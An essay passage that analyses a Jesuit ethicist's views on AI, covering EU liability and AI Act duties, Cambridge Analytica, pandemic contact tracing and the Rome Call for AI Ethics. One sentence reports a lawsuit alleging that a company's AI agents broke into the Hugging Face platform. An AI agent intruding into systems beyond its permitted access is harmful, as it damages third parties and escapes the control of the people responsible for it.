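Even under the new rules, one of the 25 missed patients might get nothing from the manufacturer. She would have to show that the program fell short of the safety people are entitled to expect, which may be hard if the company disclosed that it misses a quarter of cases. The 45 people with false alarms could not claim for ordinary worry, since the directive covers psychological harm only when it is medically recognised. If the hospital chose its threshold from a range the manufacturer had planned for, a claim against the hospital would probably fall under national negligence law. ActuIA's *Agents IA*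 (2026) notes that companies selling AI agents under their own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agents lose.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, comes closer to Casalone's stages because it imposes duties before anything goes wrong. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes the providers of foundation models from those who fine-tune them, integrate them into products or deploy them. *Article 26* (AI Act Service Desk) requires organisations that deploy high-risk systems to follow the instructions, ensure competent human oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Under *Article 25* (AI Act Service Desk), a deployer who rebrands or substantially modifies such a system takes on the provider's role. A hospital that rebuilt a program, for example, could not leave all responsibility for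 the result to its original maker.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that authorities began enforcing the Act and new transparency rules on 2 August 2026. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since late July, postponed the high-risk duties. They start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws, which would normally include a diagnostic program. The regulation also softened the duty to educate staff about AI. Companies must support their employees' learning but need not guarantee that they reach any particular level.

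The most direct remedy for the problem of many hands is in a code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people who hold them adequate staff, money, information and computing power. These assignments establish in advance who in the company answers for what. However, the code concerns only the developer's own organisation and does not help to divide responsibility between a developer and a hospital.

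Responsibility is harder to assign for harm that occurs during testing. The product liability directive exempts a manufacturer that proves it never put the product on the market or into service. Jahangir (2026) says in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents with AI agents have intensified the debate over who should be responsible for harm before commercial release. In November 2026, the *Los Angeles Times* reported that California had sued OpenAI, alleging that a break-in by the company's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

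The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 but later withdrew it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament are divided over bringing such rules back. The withdrawn directive would have made it easier for victims to prove that someone's fault had caused the harm. This made it closer than the product rules to Casalone's question of who acted wrongly as well as who should pay.

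## Technology and the common good

Liability law compensates particular people, such as a patient whose illness a program missed. Casalone also worries about harm to a whole society, for which no individual could sue. In Catholic teaching, such harm damages the common good, the social conditions that allow all people, as groups and as individuals, to flourish. The common good differs from the largest total benefit. Santoro (2025), in *Chiesa cattolica e intelligenza artificiale*, quotes the theologian J. L. Martínez, who says the common good must leave nobody out. A clinic that moves all its bookings to an app may save time for 95 patients in a hundred, but it fails the common good if the other five can no longer see a doctor.

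### Why digital technology is not neutral

In his 2020 La Civiltà Cattolica article, Casalone calls it naive to treat digital technology as neutral, as if whether it does good or harm depended only on the user. He argues, often in Francis's words, that digital technologies are now so widespread that people no longer notice them. They speed up tasks, but they also shape how people think and deal with one another. Because distant things come within reach and searches take seconds, people tend to lose their sense of limits and, with it, their sense of difference. Casalone refers here to the philosopher Byung-Chul Han.

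People leave traces online, mostly without realising it. Companies store these traces and use algorithms to predict and influence what people do and feel. A few firms therefore know a great deal about people who know almost nothing about them. Casalone agrees with Francis that this imbalance weakens critical thinking, concentrates wealth as well as knowledge, and puts democratic societies at serious risk. He thinks it also obscures these technologies' enormous potential to help people take part in public life and share goods that should be open to everyone.

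Casalone finds the usual comparison of data to oil inadequate and prefers that of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who says data are like the air we breathe. Smith's comparison captures how completely data surround people, but it doesn't fit Casalone's complaint that a few private companies control the data, since nobody owns the air.

Someone who thinks technology is neutral could reply that all of this concerns how companies use it. To answer this, Casalone needs a case in which the design itself was morally wrong. His first example is such a case, though not for the reason he gives.

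### Cambridge Analytica

Casalone writes that Cambridge Analytica influenced the US presidential election of 2017 and the Brexit referendum of 2018. Both votes took place in 2016. More seriously, investigators never established that the company influenced them.

The data came from a personality quiz that Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University academic, ran on Facebook. The UK data protection regulator, the ICO (2020), described the scheme in a letter to Parliament closing its investigation. About 300,000 people used Kogan's app, which collected their data and that of their Facebook friends, unless the friends had restricted this in their settings. Facebook estimated that the app reached up to 87 million people. Kogan used the quiz results and people's "likes" to predict personality traits. He and Cambridge Analytica then matched some 30 million American voters, by name, date of birth and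 location, to files the company already held. Each voter was scored on such things as likely party support, so that campaigns could aim advertisements at groups of similar people.

The ICO was unimpressed by the company's technology, which relied mostly on standard methods and freely available software. Its predictions were probably much less accurate for people whose data it had not used to build its models, and some of its own staff were sceptical. Its claim to hold over 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults appeared to be exaggerated. The ICO suspected that some of Kogan's data was used in the 2016 presidential campaign, but could not determine which data, if any, a particular part of the campaign had used. The data Kogan shared with the company concerned American voters, so nobody could have used it in the Brexit campaign. The company itself only made some initial enquiries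 about working on the referendum.

Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) objected to press coverage that treated these findings as a general acquittal, pointing out that the regulator had written a letter of limited scope rather than an official report. That is fair. The letter describes what the company did with the data and does not measure whether any advertisement changed a vote. It also appeared six months after Casalone's article. But he could have known that the influence was in doubt. In November 2018, as SCL's *ICO Report on its Investigation into the Use of Data Analytics* (2018) records, the commissioner had already written that "we may never know" whether voters were unknowingly influenced. (This SCL is the Society for Computers and Law, not Cambridge Analytica's parent company, which had the same initials.)

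The case supports Casalone's view of technology, although it does not show that anyone successfully manipulated an election. Facebook's default settings let one person who took a quiz hand over the data of hundreds of others who had never heard of it. Somebody at Facebook chose those defaults, and that was a moral choice even if none of the advertisements worked.

### Tracking people during the pandemic

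Casalone's second example is the phone apps that China and South Korea were using, as he wrote, to trace where people had been and whom they had met. He acknowledges that the purpose was to contain Covid-19, but fears that an emergency makes people accept surveillance of unprecedented precision. He describes the logic of this surveillance as "biopolitical", a term for power that governs a population through people's bodies and health.

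Casalone's idea of relational autonomy supports both sides here. During an epidemic, a person's movements affect others just as the decision to wear a mask does, so health officials have a good reason to want to know about them. It then matters who holds the data and what else they can do with them. In June 2022, officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou turned the health codes of bank depositors red, which stopped them from travelling to protest about their frozen savings. Casalone feared this kind of control, and it did not require a sophisticated algorithm.

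In spring 2020, Apple and Google built a different system that made such misuse much harder. Phones recorded encounters by Bluetooth and kept the records on the device, so governments had no central list of people's contacts. But this also let the two companies set the terms on which governments could trace infections. Britain gave up its own centralised app that June, partly because it worked badly on iPhones.

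### Trust in people and trust in machines

When Otheo asked how AI changes human beings, Casalone named a danger he thinks people seldom notice. AI gives the impression that it can uncover every detail of a situation, and this may erode people's trust in things, in one another and in institutions. He thinks people need this trust to live in the world in a human way. Without it, they might surrender blindly to technology while distrusting everything and everyone else.

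Casalone does not explain how detailed information leads to distrust, but one possible explanation is that people need trust when they cannot check. A mother who lets her fourteen-year-old son cycle to a friend's house trusts him to go there. If she follows his phone on a map, she no longer needs to trust him, and he gets no chance to show that he is trustworthy. If the signal then drops for twenty minutes, she may suspect him before she considers a fault in the app.

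She still trusts somebody, the company that runs the map, but she knows it far less well than she knows her son and cannot question it face to face. This connects the argument about trust with the one about data, because people who rely on a system instead of a person often depend more on the few firms that already know so much about them.

Checking can also build trust. Restaurant inspections allow people to eat food cooked by strangers, and patients may trust a hospital more once it publishes its death rates. Casalone offers no evidence that AI makes people trust others less. Even if surveys found less trust among heavy AI users, the reason might be that distrustful people prefer to ask a machine.

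### The Rome Call

Casalone's remedy is broad cooperation, modelled on the Rome Call. The Call's first signatories, on 28 February 2020, were Paglia for the Pontifical Academy for Life, Brad Smith for Microsoft, John Kelly III for IBM, Qu Dongyu for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, and Paola Pisano, Italy's minister for innovation.

The text has three parts, which Santoro reproduces at length. The part on ethics draws on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and adds that people must always know when they are dealing with a machine. The part on education says that old people should have access to offline services during the digital transition, which is close to Casalone's own concern for them. It also says that schools should prepare people to work for the community even when they gain nothing from it themselves. The third part is headed "Rights" in English, but Casalone calls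 it *diritto*, which can also mean law, and he emphasises the need to turn principles into effective regulation. This part proposes a "duty of explanation", covering both a system's purpose and its decision criteria, and encourages new rules for riskier technologies such as facial recognition.

The Call ends with six principles:

- **Transparency:** AI systems must, in principle, be explainable.
- **Inclusion:** The needs of all human beings count, so that everyone can benefit and develop.
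- **Responsibility:** Those who design and deploy AI must proceed responsibly and transparently.
- **Impartiality:** Nobody should create bias or act on it.
- **Reliability:** A system has to function reliably.
- **Security and privacy:** Systems must be secure and protect the privacy of the people who use them.

Two of these are nearly circular, since responsibility means acting responsibly and reliability means working reliably. Transparency is more demanding. Fortune (2020) reported that some of the most effective algorithms are extremely hard to interpret, and that some researchers feared such a requirement would delay useful applications in medicine. The Call's words "in principle" left some room for these systems. The summary on its website, RenAIssance Foundation's *The call*, omits those words and requires AI systems to be "understandable to all", a standard that no large language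 model meets today.

Casalone says the Call belongs to everyone who commits to it and is not a joint declaration, an agreement or a treaty. All signers have equal standing, and nobody is responsible for controlling the others or enforcing the contents. Santoro quotes M. Ventura, who instead calls it a special kind of concordat with the digital multinationals. A concordat is a treaty between the Holy See and a state, so the comparison gives the Call more legal weight than it has. But it does highlight that the Vatican approached these companies much as it would approach governments.

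The drafters turned to human rights to find common language. Casalone admits that rights depend on some view of what a human being is, but he thinks people of different cultures and religions can agree on them without sharing that view. The Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain made the same point about the Universal Declaration in the 1940s. The Call takes this approach to the common good. Without using the term, it asks for conditions that "allow both groups and individual members to strive to fully express themselves", which is close to the Second Vatican Council's 1965 definition. Muslims, atheists and IBM executives could all sign that. They might still disagree about contact tracing, because rights stated so generally do not settle how to weigh one person's privacy against another's health.

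### Algorethics and the example of bioethics

Algorethics is the proposed discipline of building ethical judgement into the development of algorithms. Casalone cites the Franciscan theologian Paolo Benanti for the word. In *Algor-etica e moral-algo in difesa dell'umano nell'era delle IA*, Mioli (2026) attributes the word to Luigi Lombardi Vallauri and says Benanti made algorethics a systematic discipline. Pope Francis used the word in November 2019, when he appealed to computer engineers to take personal responsibility for the future they were building.

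The Rome Call describes the method as "ethics by design", which means considering ethics at every step from the start. Contact tracing that keeps its records on the phone is a good example, because its design protects privacy without depending on officials to behave well later.

Casalone does not want the ethics of algorithms to stand alone, because the technologies are converging. He groups four fields under the acronym NBIC: nanotechnology (which works at the scale of a millionth of a millimetre), biology, information technology and the cognitive sciences. Researchers use computers to redesign genes, for example, and are exploring DNA as a way to store computer data. In the Otheo interview, he mentions two questions that arise from such combinations and that an ethics of algorithms alone would not answer. The first is whether medicine should only heal people or may also enhance them. The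 second is whether there are limits to research on organoids, which are tissues grown from stem cells with the three-dimensional structure of an organ such as the liver or brain.

He also sees a parallel with the origins of bioethics, a term launched by V. R. Potter's book *Bioethics: Bridge to the Future* in 1971. He says practitioners prompted the ethical debate in both cases, first geneticists and doctors and now data and computer scientists. He hopes the two disciplines will work together.

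Casalone leaves out one lesson from the history of bioethics. In 1972, Americans learned that government doctors had spent forty years observing hundreds of Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, without properly treating them. Two years later, Congress passed a law requiring review boards for much research on human beings, and such a board can refuse to let a trial begin. Casalone once sat on a similar body, a cancer institute's ethics committee. The Rome Call provides for no comparable body that could stop a company from releasing a product.

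### What signing has changed

A company could sign the Call, benefit from being photographed with an archbishop, and carry on as before. Fortune expected critics to find the Call vague, impractical and short of enforcement mechanisms, like other AI charters. An inventory Mioli cited had counted 173 sets of such guidelines by April 2020.

Casalone concedes in reply that signers may not yet meet all the recommendations, but says they publicly take responsibility for putting them into practice in their own work, even if this means "paying the costs". A public promise has some force, since employees, customers and journalists can quote it back at the company. But they first have to find out what the company is doing, and Casalone himself argues that outsiders know very little about these firms.

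The best evidence for his reply would be a company giving up something profitable because of the Call. Facial recognition is a rough test, because the Call mentions it. In June 2020, less than four months after signing, IBM told the US Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police departments until there was a federal law. But in the same week Amazon, which was not one of the first signers, also suspended police use of its product. All three acted during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, which explain the timing better than the Call does.

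Other evidence is no stronger. Santoro connects the Call with the internal principles of IBM and Google, but both companies first published theirs in 2018, two years before the Call. On the first anniversary, FAO quoted its director-general as saying the organisation was "fully committed" to the Call, and Microsoft recalled joining the Academy to honour the six principles. Both statements reaffirm support for the Call, but neither shows what the organisation did differently.

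The Call is still gathering support in late 2026. According to the Vatican, Francis established the RenAIssance Foundation, based at the Academy, in April 2021. The foundation now runs the Call's website. Cisco and the Church of England signed the Call in April 2024, sixteen more signatories joined at a multi-religious meeting in Hiroshima that July, and Qualcomm signed in June 2025. When Salesforce signed in October 2025, the Academy's new president, Renzo Pegoraro, said the point was to put ethics into practice rather than state abstract principles (RenAIssance Foundation, *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics*, 2025). In its latest news, the foundation reports that the Academy and the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace signed a cooperation agreement on 16 November 2026.

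Mioli considers algorethics necessary but insufficient because chatbots present themselves in human terms, and their users may become emotionally dependent, open to manipulation or less able to empathise with other people. Mioli therefore wants to supplement the safeguard built into the machine with one on the user's side, called "moral-algo". It includes experimental rules for removing human-sounding language from both the chatbot's answers and users' prompts. A user might write "list the arguments for moving house" instead of "what would you do if you were me?" Casalone could accept this addition, since he calls educating users insufficient rather than useless, but users who follow the rules would still disclose personal information to the company, such as the fact that they are thinking of moving.

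Casalone's remedy does not fully address the problem he diagnoses. He fears that a few firms know too much about everyone else. A duty of explanation would tell people more about how the firms' systems work, and the privacy principle would rule out some uses of data. But the Call's three parts and six principles set no limit on how much data or market power one company may have, so a firm could follow every principle and still know more about a country's citizens than their government does.

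In a message for 1 January 2024, which Santoro quotes, Francis went further than the Call and urged the world's nations to adopt a binding international treaty on the development and use of AI. In May 2026 Leo XIV issued an encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. An encyclical is a letter in which a pope teaches on his own authority, so he can criticise concentrated digital power without first agreeing the wording with the companies that hold it. The Academy could not do that in a text it wanted Microsoft and IBM to sign. But an encyclical has no more legal force over technology companies than the Call has, and no company has to sign it.
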